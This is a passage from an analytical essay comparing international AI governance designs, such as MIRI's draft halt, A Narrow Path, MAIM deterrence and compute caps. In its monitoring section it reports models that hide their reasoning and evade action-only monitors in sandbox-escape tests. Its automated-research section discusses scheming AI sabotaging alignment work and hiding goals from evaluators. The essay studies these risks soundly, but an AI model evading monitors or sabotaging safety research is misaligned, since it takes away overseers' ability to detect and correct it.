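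Each government can therefore find evidence that the other would race. Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect said in an October interview (张, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*) that if one side refused limits, other countries would have little reason to slow down alone. He recommended that China and the United States first agree on red lines for loss of control and criminal misuse, and start with monitoring and responding to incidents.

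Sharing incident reports is a sensible place to begin. It could build trust and also change leaders' estimates of *p*, because a president may take a warning from a rival's laboratory more seriously than one from a campaign group. But a government could also conclude from the reports that its rival was further ahead than it had thought, and race harder.

### Groups outside government control

Sanctions and strikes are designed for governments, which have exports to lose and territory to defend. A criminal gang or an extremist movement may have neither, and some extremists might not mind a catastrophe. The best way to stop such groups is to keep them from getting what they need to build dangerous AI.

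Enforcement is feasible for now because AI development needs specialised chips. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, and a group that hid them would still need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The group couldn't make its own chips, because an advanced chip factory depends on suppliers in many countries. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this protection, and a group that found a very different way to build AI might not need specialised chips.

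The most capable non-state group would probably be a company, or a team of researchers who left one. They would already know how to train leading models, and might move to a country that hadn't joined the agreement. MIRI's draft would deny that country chips and require members to punish forbidden research at home. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This might discourage researchers from travelling, but it would do little to deter someone who expected to succeed and become too powerful to arrest.

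If the host government cooperated, police could raid the building. If it refused, or was too weak to act, MIRI's draft would allow other members to take protective action against the group. That would mean using force on the territory of a state that might have done nothing wrong, and would carry some of the same dangers as a strike on a government project. Help with policing and inspections would be a much better first response in a weak state.

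A halt also can't take back the models that people have already downloaded. A gang doesn't need superintelligence to attack a hospital's computers, and Bessent complained in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models. He was arguing for keeping the US lead, but such attacks also give the US and China a reason to cooperate, since either could be the victim. Exchanging warnings about stolen models and smuggled chips would be much easier to agree on than a halt, because neither government would have to give up any advantage over the other.

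## The research phase and the conditions for lifting the halt

A halt only delays dangerous AI development, and the third phase of *A Narrow Path* describes how to use that time. Researchers would try to develop a science of intelligence, so that people could predict what an AI system will do before building it. They would also try to develop engineering methods that make systems safe by design. MIRI's draft is less specific about the research but says more about when the halt might end.

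### A science of intelligence

Miotti compares the science of intelligence to the science of temperature. People could always tell hot from cold, but they had no good way to measure the difference until a few centuries ago. Thermometers made precise predictions possible, and before anyone lights a boiler, engineers can now calculate how much pressure it must withstand. With an equally mature science of intelligence, a developer could use a planned model's design, data and compute to predict how well it would write software, persuade people or break into computers, and what it would be unable to do.

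Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a regulator could then find the point at which AI becomes superintelligent, apply a safety factor to set a lower limit, and forbid anything above that limit. Engineers routinely do this, for example by allowing a cable that breaks at 100 tonnes to carry only 20. But they know the cable's breaking load, whereas nobody knows at what point AI becomes superintelligent or what units to measure that in.

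Miotti thinks machine learning has neglected this work because researchers chase scores on standard tests. Developers optimise for the tests, and models sometimes train on the questions. Even harder tests show only which of two models is better, not what either could do in a real job. Miotti would give AI the same work as remote employees and record exactly where it fails. Knowing that a model can do 80% of a salesperson's job would be more useful to a government than knowing its exam score.

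In an August 2026 episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggests studying AI models with the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. One cautionary example is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. An AI model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons, for instance by memorising them, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will handle a new problem.

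Docker objected that engineers usually build things before they have a grand theory. They had steam engines long before they understood thermodynamics, a comparison the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also makes in the Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*. Miotti agreed that companies can build AI this way and are doing so. But survivors of a factory explosion can learn from it, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn.

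That is a good reason not to reach superintelligence by trial and error. It is a weaker reason to avoid trial and error with today's models, whose failures are survivable and provide much of the data that a science of intelligence would need. Miotti seems to accept this, since he wants the theory to be based on experiments. He also admits that theory doesn't protect us completely. The designers of nuclear weapons understood the physics well, yet some of their test explosions were far larger than they expected.

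### Measuring and monitoring in 2026

METR's time horizons are close to what Miotti wants, because they compare AI with skilled people on the same tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours.

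According to the same report, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks, so those people's results are no longer a very useful benchmark. Much research also has no checkable answer. METR found that models are improving on such hard-to-score tasks too, but it is difficult to say by how much.

Even a perfect version of this test would fall short of the science Miotti describes, because METR can run it only on a model that already exists. METR can extend the trend to guess the length of the tasks the next model will complete, but it can't tell from the trend whether that model could design a pathogen. A halt would at least give researchers time to study one generation of models properly before the next arrived.

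Overseers also have more trouble seeing what models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. It also reported that recent models, when instructed to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did if the monitor saw only their actions. According to the institute, other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

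The models had instructions to escape, so the sandbox results are evidence that they have the ability, not that they would try without being told to. But a safety plan that relies on monitoring models has to work even if one does try on its own. If the trend continues, models will become harder for researchers to supervise with each year that passes without a halt.

### Safe-by-design engineering

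To make a system safe by design, engineers would first write an exact specification of what it must do and must never do. They would then prove mathematically that the system meets it. Miotti cites mature fields where engineers have used such proofs, such as software for military helicopters and nuclear plants. The proofs take a lot of work, so he would begin with the most important components and with explicit assumptions, such as a fixed amount of compute and no internet access.

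Writing the specification is the hard part. An engineer can require that an autopilot never tilt an aircraft by more than a certain angle, because instruments can measure the angle. Requiring that an AI chemist never help anyone make a poison is harder, because the engineer would have to define "help" and "poison" in a way that covers every molecule and every customer. If those definitions were wrong, a valid proof could show that the AI met them even though it could still help someone make a poison.

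Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this problem. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a programme that would use mathematical models to give advanced AI rigorous engineering safeguards. In 2024, Miotti hoped that AI would speed up the proofs. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so deciding what to prove may be harder than proving it.

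*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different approach, a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and his co-authors also want to stop it from influencing the events it predicts, as an election forecast might influence the vote. They expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, unlike current AI. It would suit a halt well because people could get help with science without having to trust an agent. But they concede that somebody could turn it into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes, so governments would still have to control who could use it.

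Success in the research phase would remove the danger of losing control of AI, but people could still misuse it. Miotti expects controllable AI to resemble a more powerful AlphaFold for most of chemistry and biology, which could help people design new pathogens as well as medicines. GUARD, his proposed international laboratory, might therefore release some systems only to member governments.

### MIRI's conditions for ending the halt

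Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems successfully over several years.
- Experts have reached an established consensus on which methods work for superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. Scher and colleagues present all of this as open to debate, and the article on revising their draft agreement includes none of these conditions.

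The first condition is hard to interpret because, during the halt, researchers could test their methods only on existing models or small new ones. Ten years of success with those wouldn't prove that the methods work on a superintelligence, which might understand the tests and behave well until they were over. The monitored project would probably have to provide that evidence by building slightly stronger systems and checking each one before going further. The halt would then end gradually, and somebody would have to predict at every step whether the next system was safe to build. MIRI's plan for ending the halt therefore seems to depend on the science that ControlAI wants.

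A consensus may be even further away, since experts' estimates of the danger still range from under 10% to near certainty. Governments could make the standard more practical by agreeing on tests before the research starts. For example, one team could secretly train a harmful goal into a small model, and other teams would have to find and remove it. If they regularly failed, the field wouldn't be ready. Success would still be incomplete evidence about stronger models, but better evidence than a vote among experts.

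#### Who would decide

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree that the conditions were met, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. Other members could recommend amendments, which the two powers would have to consider but could reject.

Scher and colleagues value the double veto because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure. It should work well when only one government is impatient, but it offers no protection if both are in recession and their companies are promising rapid growth. ControlAI's national bans would be easier to undo, because an ordinary majority in a country's legislature could repeal them.

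A fixed term wouldn't necessarily settle when the halt ends. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and its members then extended it indefinitely. Biologists paused some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974, and at the Asilomar conference the next year they agreed on guidelines that allowed most of the work to resume but still prohibited the most dangerous experiments. They could resume so soon because they had ways to contain the organisms, such as using bacteria that can't survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers have no comparably dependable way to contain a system that is smarter than they are.

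In November 2024, the futurist David Wood proposed on his blog dw2 that countries decide in advance what to do if the science of intelligence goes well or badly. They would begin with restrictions like those in *A Narrow Path*, then pause all significant improvements to AI if the science went badly, or potentially let a single global organisation work towards superintelligence if it went well. This is a useful addition, because twenty years could pass without the science succeeding. But Wood doesn't explain how governments would tell whether it was going well, and companies waiting to resume would probably be more optimistic about that than anyone else.

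The research may also have a deadline, because a halt that waits too long for a perfect solution could give a secret AI project time to succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *Plan A*, that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate assumes AI keeps advancing in the open, so a secret project under MIRI's research ban would presumably take longer.

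### Letting AI do the alignment research

The main objection to the research phase is that a halt might deprive researchers of the advanced AI they most need. Some failures may appear only in frontier models, so nobody could learn to fix them by studying weaker ones. AI might also do alignment research much faster than people, in which case banning better AI would delay both dangerous systems and the research needed to make them safe.

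Work at Anthropic gives the second point some support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

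This is a real achievement, but people already knew how to measure these ten failures, and the most dangerous failures may be much harder to measure. A model that hides its goals well will look the same as a model with no hidden goals. It will already have a perfect score, so an agent can't improve the score.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could choose between two safety proposals, a task closer to scientific judgement. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and an average of 50% for random guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports a rerun in which two other newer models scored near chance.

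People scored 77%, disagreeing with the labels on nearly one pair in four, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little. But if this kind of judgement came automatically with greater ability, the newer models should have done noticeably better, and they didn't. For now, AI seems good at finding a method that improves a given score but bad at recognising which research is worth doing. People would have to choose among the results, and a thousand AI researchers could produce far more proposals than people could read.

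#### MIRI's reply

MIRI's argument against relying on automated research starts from the claim that the first AI systems able to do it would have to be either already aligned, or misaligned but controlled well enough for people to get useful work out of them. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely, and that it would be hard to know whether either was true. Others who are more hopeful about the approach share part of this worry. One requirement in *What's the short timeline plan?* is that the first AI to significantly speed up alignment research "isn't successfully scheming".

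A scheming AI could sabotage the research by proposing methods that looked sound but left its successors free to pursue other goals. The *TASTE* results suggest that other AI models would be poor judges of these proposals. Human reviewers would do better, but they might not keep up.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of *Plan A*, describes it in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would keep raising a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when models were about as capable as the most brilliant people. Billions of copies of these models would work on alignment in guarded data centres. Outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AI models from other companies and countries would watch everything the researchers did and report anything suspicious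 to people. Alexander admits that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends a similar stopping point, on the grounds that control stops working once AI is capable enough. If people hand safety research over to AI, it would be safest to use systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. This is sensible advice, but nobody knows how capable an AI the job requires. The research plan is also unfinished. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the original roadmap carries a warning that it is "a very rough draft".

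#### What researchers could still do during a halt

Automated alignment research could continue during a halt, because people could still use existing models. Most experiments on small models would also be legal under MIRI's limits. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of one). Retraining a model with 8 billion weights on a billion tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a two-hundredth of the amount at which MIRI would start to require monitoring. Anthropic's agents could probably have done much of their work under such a halt.

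The disagreement is largely about whether today's models are good enough assistants for alignment research. They are much better than those available when MIRI published its draft in November 2025, so halting now would set back that research less than halting then would have. A more capable model might help more, but it would also be harder to monitor, and the *TASTE* rerun gives little reason to expect that it would have better judgement. On this evidence, MIRI has the better case for stopping before AI reaches the level that *Plan A* proposes. The case would weaken if, after some years, work on existing models stopped producing results, because researchers would then need stronger models to make progress. At that point, a small, closely monitored increase in capability would make more sense than a return to open competition.

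MIRI is less convincing about the research itself. Its 2024 strategy gave priority to policy and public communication because MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time unless policy provided more time. In a discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one participant pointed out that a pause is useful only if people use the extra time for something specific, and asked why the institute wasn't sponsoring more research. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, to keep supporting it. A small organisation can reasonably specialise, but governments that agreed to a halt would need a much larger research programme ready to start.

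They would also need to decide how open the research should be. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that frontier training centres should publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, so that more people can work on safety. MIRI would forbid publishing research that makes AI more capable. Some alignment methods also make AI more capable, because a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful. An overcautious research division could therefore ban some of the work that might allow the halt to be lifted.

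### Making people smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, favour a more radical use of the time, which is to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment. The attraction is that enhanced researchers would still have human motives, so getting their help wouldn't require aligning a new kind of mind first.

However, if parents used genetic selection to have more intelligent children, a child born on the first day of a 20-year halt would just be starting a research career when the halt ended. Enhancement would require either a much longer halt or a way to make adults substantially more intelligent, and no such method exists. Governments would also have to deal with the safety of the procedures, the consent of the children, and the advantage to families and countries with early access. Enhancement could be a useful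 second line of research for a halt lasting several decades, but a 20-year plan can't depend on it.

### The cost of forgone benefits

Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the downsides of their agreement, along with losses for industry and financial markets. The lost benefits could be very large. Alexander imagines that *Plan A* could bring cancer cures by 2035 and economic growth fast enough to pay every citizen a generous income. These are hopes about a scenario in which America makes only good decisions, but even if only some of them came true, a long delay could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented.

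A rough calculation shows how much depends on the research. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a halt that delays it by 20 years would result in 120 million deaths that AI would have prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1.5% chance of everyone dying has the same expected death toll. The halt would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to lower the risk by more than 7.5 points.

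Someone who puts the danger at 10% could therefore support a 20-year halt even if they had high hopes for AI, provided the research removed most of the danger. If it removed none, the halt would only postpone the catastrophe, and people would have given up the benefits in exchange for 20 more years. Those years would be worth a great deal to the people alive then, but far less than a solution. The calculation also leaves out future generations and nonfatal illnesses. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for reducing the risk of extinction, while counting nonfatal illnesses would strengthen the case for getting the benefits sooner.

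The same figures can help decide when a halt should end. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, each extra year of delay has to lower the risk by about 0.075 percentage points to outweigh the deaths AI would have prevented. That reduction is easy to achieve early in the research but may not be later, especially if the chance of a secret project is rising. Alexander adds that people would spend longer at risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers without advanced AI to help prevent them. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

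People would keep some of AI's benefits during the halt. Wood argues that passive AI, which doesn't act on its own, could deliver the main economic and humanitarian benefits without superintelligence. He concedes that this is less plausible if governments block all improvements to AI. ControlAI's licences would leave more room for new models than MIRI's limits, which would allow specialised tools but keep most general ones at about their present level. Patients whose diseases today's AI can't help to cure would suffer much of the harm from MIRI's stricter limits, and would have a strong claim to know how researchers were using the time.

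## Other international designs compared with the phased halt

Most other plans try to keep more of AI's benefits than a long halt would. Some let development continue until testers find something dangerous, while others restrict only the largest or most autonomous systems. Governments could also act without a treaty, either by threatening to sabotage a rival's project or by trying to stay far enough ahead to have time for safety work.

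### Stopping when testers find a danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause a model's development only if a national AI safety institute found the risk unacceptable. The institutes would set a compute threshold above which every developer, civilian or military, would have to let an institute test the model during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Each government would enforce pauses on its own territory, and no international laboratory would get an exemption like GUARD's.

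The treaty's wording leaves unclear whether governments must pause development when an institute can't tell if a model's risk is acceptable. The institute is supposed to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but governments have to pause only if it determines that the risk isn't. Testers can't conclude either about most leading models, and the British institute has stated that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. If doubt is enough to require a pause, the treaty would stop nearly all frontier development; otherwise, it might stop very little.

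The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* is more cautious under uncertainty. Countries would first sign a general convention on goals and principles, then add protocols on particular problems, such as military AI or sharing AI's economic gains. The first protocol would deal with catastrophic risks. AI with negligible global risk would need no international rules, and riskier systems would need licences. The two highest risk tiers, described earlier, would require a joint laboratory and, at the top, an outright ban.

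A political council would decide how much risk to tolerate, and a scientific commission would assess how risky each kind of system was. If scientists disagreed, the council would rely on the most conservative of their reasonable estimates. The proposal suggests looking to other industries for guidance, such as nuclear power, where plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, so a council that applied anything like the nuclear standard would forbid further frontier development almost at once. But the council could let development continue by choosing to tolerate more risk.

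### Controlling chips and capping compute

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using access to chips to make countries regulate AI. An International AI Agency would certify that each country's rules for large training runs met common standards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to uncertified countries until they complied. Belfield also proposes a US-led project with allies and private companies, which could eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

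The plan could work because chips go out of date quickly and few companies can make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 for internationally controlled nuclear goods. The producers are in the United States and allied countries, so the plan could start without China, and Belfield thinks it probably would. The plan would at least offer China a route back to advanced chips, which today's export controls don't.

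Belfield's plan aims to make frontier AI safer, not to stop it. It assumes that leading models will keep needing enormous computing clusters, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that both this plan and the conditional treaty depend on technology that governments can't yet rely on, such as chips that measure their own use. Belfield's first steps, a chip registry and random audits, could begin without that technology.

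*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes combining the compute caps described earlier with rules about what kind of AI people may build. It defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent at one task but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. "Tool AI" can be very powerful as long as it doesn't combine all three and people can control it.

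A developer whose system did combine them would need government approval of a safety plan before training. The developer would also be liable for any harm the system caused, even without negligence, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe, or trained and run with at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow. This would give them a financial reason to build tools instead of AGI.

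Liability can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so it would have to work by deterring directors and insurers beforehand. The distinction between tools and AGI is also harder to apply than it was in early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are general, often work for hours without help, and match experts at many tasks, so a strict regulator might classify products people already use as AGI.

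*Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how the United States could begin alone. The government would ask every company with American business or American chips to stop training above the cap, and would tell other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries would follow.

### Threatening sabotage or keeping a lead

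Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone signs a treaty. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement.

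Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, but more stable versions include verification and enforcement. They want MAIM to prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states can move to a verifiable system.

A multi-state extension from 2026 would give smaller countries some of this power. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few monitored sites, and a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off a dangerous project. States with missiles could still attack a site as a last resort, even if someone had captured the organisation. This design avoids the great-power veto in MIRI's draft. However, the United States and China would have to put their most valuable chips where a coalition of smaller countries could turn them off, so it is harder to see why they would join.

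A government that preferred to keep a national lead would support its own companies and slow its rivals with export controls and better security. The best argument for this is that a leader with a comfortable margin has time to be careful, which is also one of Belfield's reasons for an allied project. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is assumed to be six months behind and to need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. These assumptions imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. The follower would slow down as it caught up, because it would have less to copy. Better security would therefore give the leader more time, as would slowing the follower's own research.

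But the time eventually runs out, and rivals may act before then. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries might start a preventive conflict to stop the United States from getting powerful AI first. It considers ways for the United States to reassure them, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' specifications. A rival would have trouble checking that the specification was genuine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

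### The designs side by side

| Design | What triggers restriction | Who decides | How long it lasts | What happens to a defector | What comes afterwards | Agreement needed to begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased halt | The law or treaty taking effect | National regulators, then international bodies; in MIRI's draft, the US and China | 20 years; in MIRI's draft, until it is safe to stop | Prosecution at home; in MIRI's draft, sanctions and possibly force | Powerful AI under human control; MIRI leaves superintelligence open | One country for the first bans; the US and China for MIRI's treaty |
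| Conditional treaty | An institute finds a model's risk unacceptable | National safety institutes | While the risk stays unacceptable | Largely left open | The developer resumes | The US and China |
| Belfield's institutions | A risky training run, or a country without certified rules | National regulators and an international agency | Until the developer or country complies | No imports of advanced chips | Supervised frontier development | The US and chip-making allies |
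| Aguirre's plan | Compute above the caps, or AI that combines the three properties | The US, then an international agency | Until developers can guarantee safety | Export controls; liability for companies | Tool AI, and possibly more if humanity chooses it | The US alone |
| Framework Convention | Risk above an agreed tier | A council with scientific advice | Until safety methods improve | Penalties that the council chooses | Looser rules as risks fall | A core group of countries |
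| MAIM | A rival's bid for dominance | Each state for itself | Some years | Sabotage | A verified agreement | None |
| Multi-state MAIM | Frontier AI outside shared sites, or dangerous use | An organisation, or a minority of its members | Until the situation is stable | Loss of compute, shutdown or attack | States regain compute for approved uses | A coalition, then the leading powers |
| National lead | A rival catching up | The leading state | As long as the lead lasts | Tighter controls on chips and technology | The leader builds powerful AI first | None |

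Most of these designs are vague about how restrictions would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found that none has specific criteria for when the treaty should end. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Governments could then raise the compute limit in steps.

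Finke's terms would let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. MIRI would require 12 months' notice and the surrender of the state's chips. Finke's terms would be much easier to sign, but a state could also abuse them much more easily because it would keep its clusters when it left.

### One laboratory under each design

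Suppose a company has 80,000 H100-equivalents and a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Inspectors find that the model leads 80% of the company's research and that managers expect to need no human researchers within three months. The company's home country belongs to whichever agreement is in force.

Under the phased halt, the company would have broken the rules long ago. ControlAI's plan would forbid AI from having a major role in AI research, and the training run was 300 times MIRI's limit. A regulator could close the project without proving that the model was dangerous. But inspectors would have missed a very large violation, and if the home government protected the company, other members would have to consider sanctions or force.

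Under the conditional treaty, the safety institute already has access to the model and could demand a pause quickly, but it would first have to decide whether automated research is an unacceptable risk in itself. The company would say that its model had passed every test and was finding ways to make AI safer. The final step would be up to a government that might be very proud of the company.

Under the Framework Convention, the scientific commission would probably put the system in one of the top two tiers, so the project would either move to the joint laboratory or stop. If countries had signed the general convention but not the safety protocol, they could do little more than hold a meeting.

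Under Belfield's institutions, the national regulator could refuse to approve the company's next training run. If it didn't, other countries could stop selling chips, but the company already has all the chips it needs for the next three months.

Under Aguirre's plan, the company is below both compute caps, but its model has all three dangerous properties. The company should therefore have had an approved safety plan, and the regulator could act if it didn't. The threat of lawsuits would also worry the directors, unless they expected to control a superintelligence before anyone could sue.

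Under a design based on sabotage, rival spies might learn what the inspectors know. An AI model that leads 80% of the research is not quite fully autonomous, so rivals would probably begin with warnings and small cyberattacks. They would have three months to decide on anything more serious. In the multi-state version, a vote by 30% of members could switch the project off, provided its chips were at a shared site.

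Under the national lead design, the leading state would probably protect a domestic company and might urge it to go faster. It would try to bring an ally's company into a joint project and cut off a rival's. Automated research would continue in at least one country.

### Recognising the danger in time

A plan with a trigger is attractive because governments would restrict a particular model based on evidence about that model, while everyone else could carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that the trigger needn't be defined exactly. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have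 to be.

David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, thinks the final stage might take only days or weeks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence needs a level of capability that rivals can detect and interrupt before it leads to smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's growing share of its AI research supports both sides, because it shows that a company can track its progress toward automation, but a foreign intelligence agency wouldn't normally have the company's records.

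Tests don't remove the uncertainty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti therefore suggests tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. The equivalent test for automated research would let a model improve itself for a month without human help, which is what testing is supposed to prevent.

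A government could choose an earlier trigger, such as AI leading half of a company's research. Inspectors could check this in the company's records, and there would probably still be time to act. But at the rate Anthropic reported, a leading company could reach that point soon, if it hasn't already. A conditional plan with a cautious trigger would therefore begin with something close to a halt for the companies that matter most. A plan with a later trigger would be easier to accept but much more likely to fail.

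The phased halt avoids this problem but is politically difficult, because governments would have to act without a clear finding of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* acknowledges that people may respond only to concrete harm. It recommends that companies report incidents, which is worth doing under any plan, so that smaller harms can build support for action.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

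Belfield makes the best case for starting small. When the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in the late 1950s, its safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. About a decade later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty made safeguards a condition of nuclear trade, and a model agreement on inspections followed in the early 1970s. The agency now has 178 member states. Belfield expects AI oversight to expand in a similar way. Countries that regulate their own companies won't want others to undercut them, so they will have a reason to close loopholes and insist on common standards.

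Small steps can grow, but a new government can also undo them, and both have happened since 2024. Belfield wrote that frontier AI regulation had become government policy, and cited an American executive order that made developers report their largest training runs. The US government had rescinded that order by March 2025, but the EU and California now have rules for large models, and the British and American testing bodies have jointly assessed a Chinese model.

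Framework conventions have a similar history. Countries agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which led to the phase-out of the most harmful chemicals. The climate convention dates from 1992, and its members are still arguing about how fast to cut emissions. Industry had affordable substitutes for many of the ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI agreement would be more like the ozone case than the climate case if Tool AI could provide most of what companies and governments want from superintelligence.

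Opponents of small steps have a strong argument that such steps could take too long. The nuclear system took more than a decade to develop, and five countries had nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, which let them keep those weapons. If MIRI is right about the danger, an AI agreement that came after the first superintelligence would be useless. Modest measures, including declarations like the Paris Call, can also let leaders claim that they have dealt with a problem.

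The most important thing about a step is what it makes easier later. A chip registry, advance notice of training runs and protection for whistleblowers would help with almost any later agreement, including a halt. A large allied project would help much less, because it would give governments and investors a stake in continuing. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that no US government would want to crash the stock market by keeping companies from profiting from AI. A halt would have to overcome the same resistance, and every new project built on the promise of frontier AI would add to it.

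### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM addresses a problem treaties often leave out, which is that states already have reasons to spy on and sabotage a project that might let a rival dominate them. States are also able to do so, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. If states are going to threaten each other anyway, the threats should be predictable. They might then persuade states to accept inspections that few would volunteer for.

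In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to take such drastic action. The reply is that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare for such action. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues raise a harder objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it doesn't support the much stronger claim that the threat would stop the race.

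*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of striking. If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and *π* is 10%, the prize must exceed 910. Greater potential damage therefore makes both sides more cautious.

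In an AGI race, as in the two-state game described earlier, waiting doesn't protect a state from a catastrophe its rival causes, so *D* drops out of the calculation.

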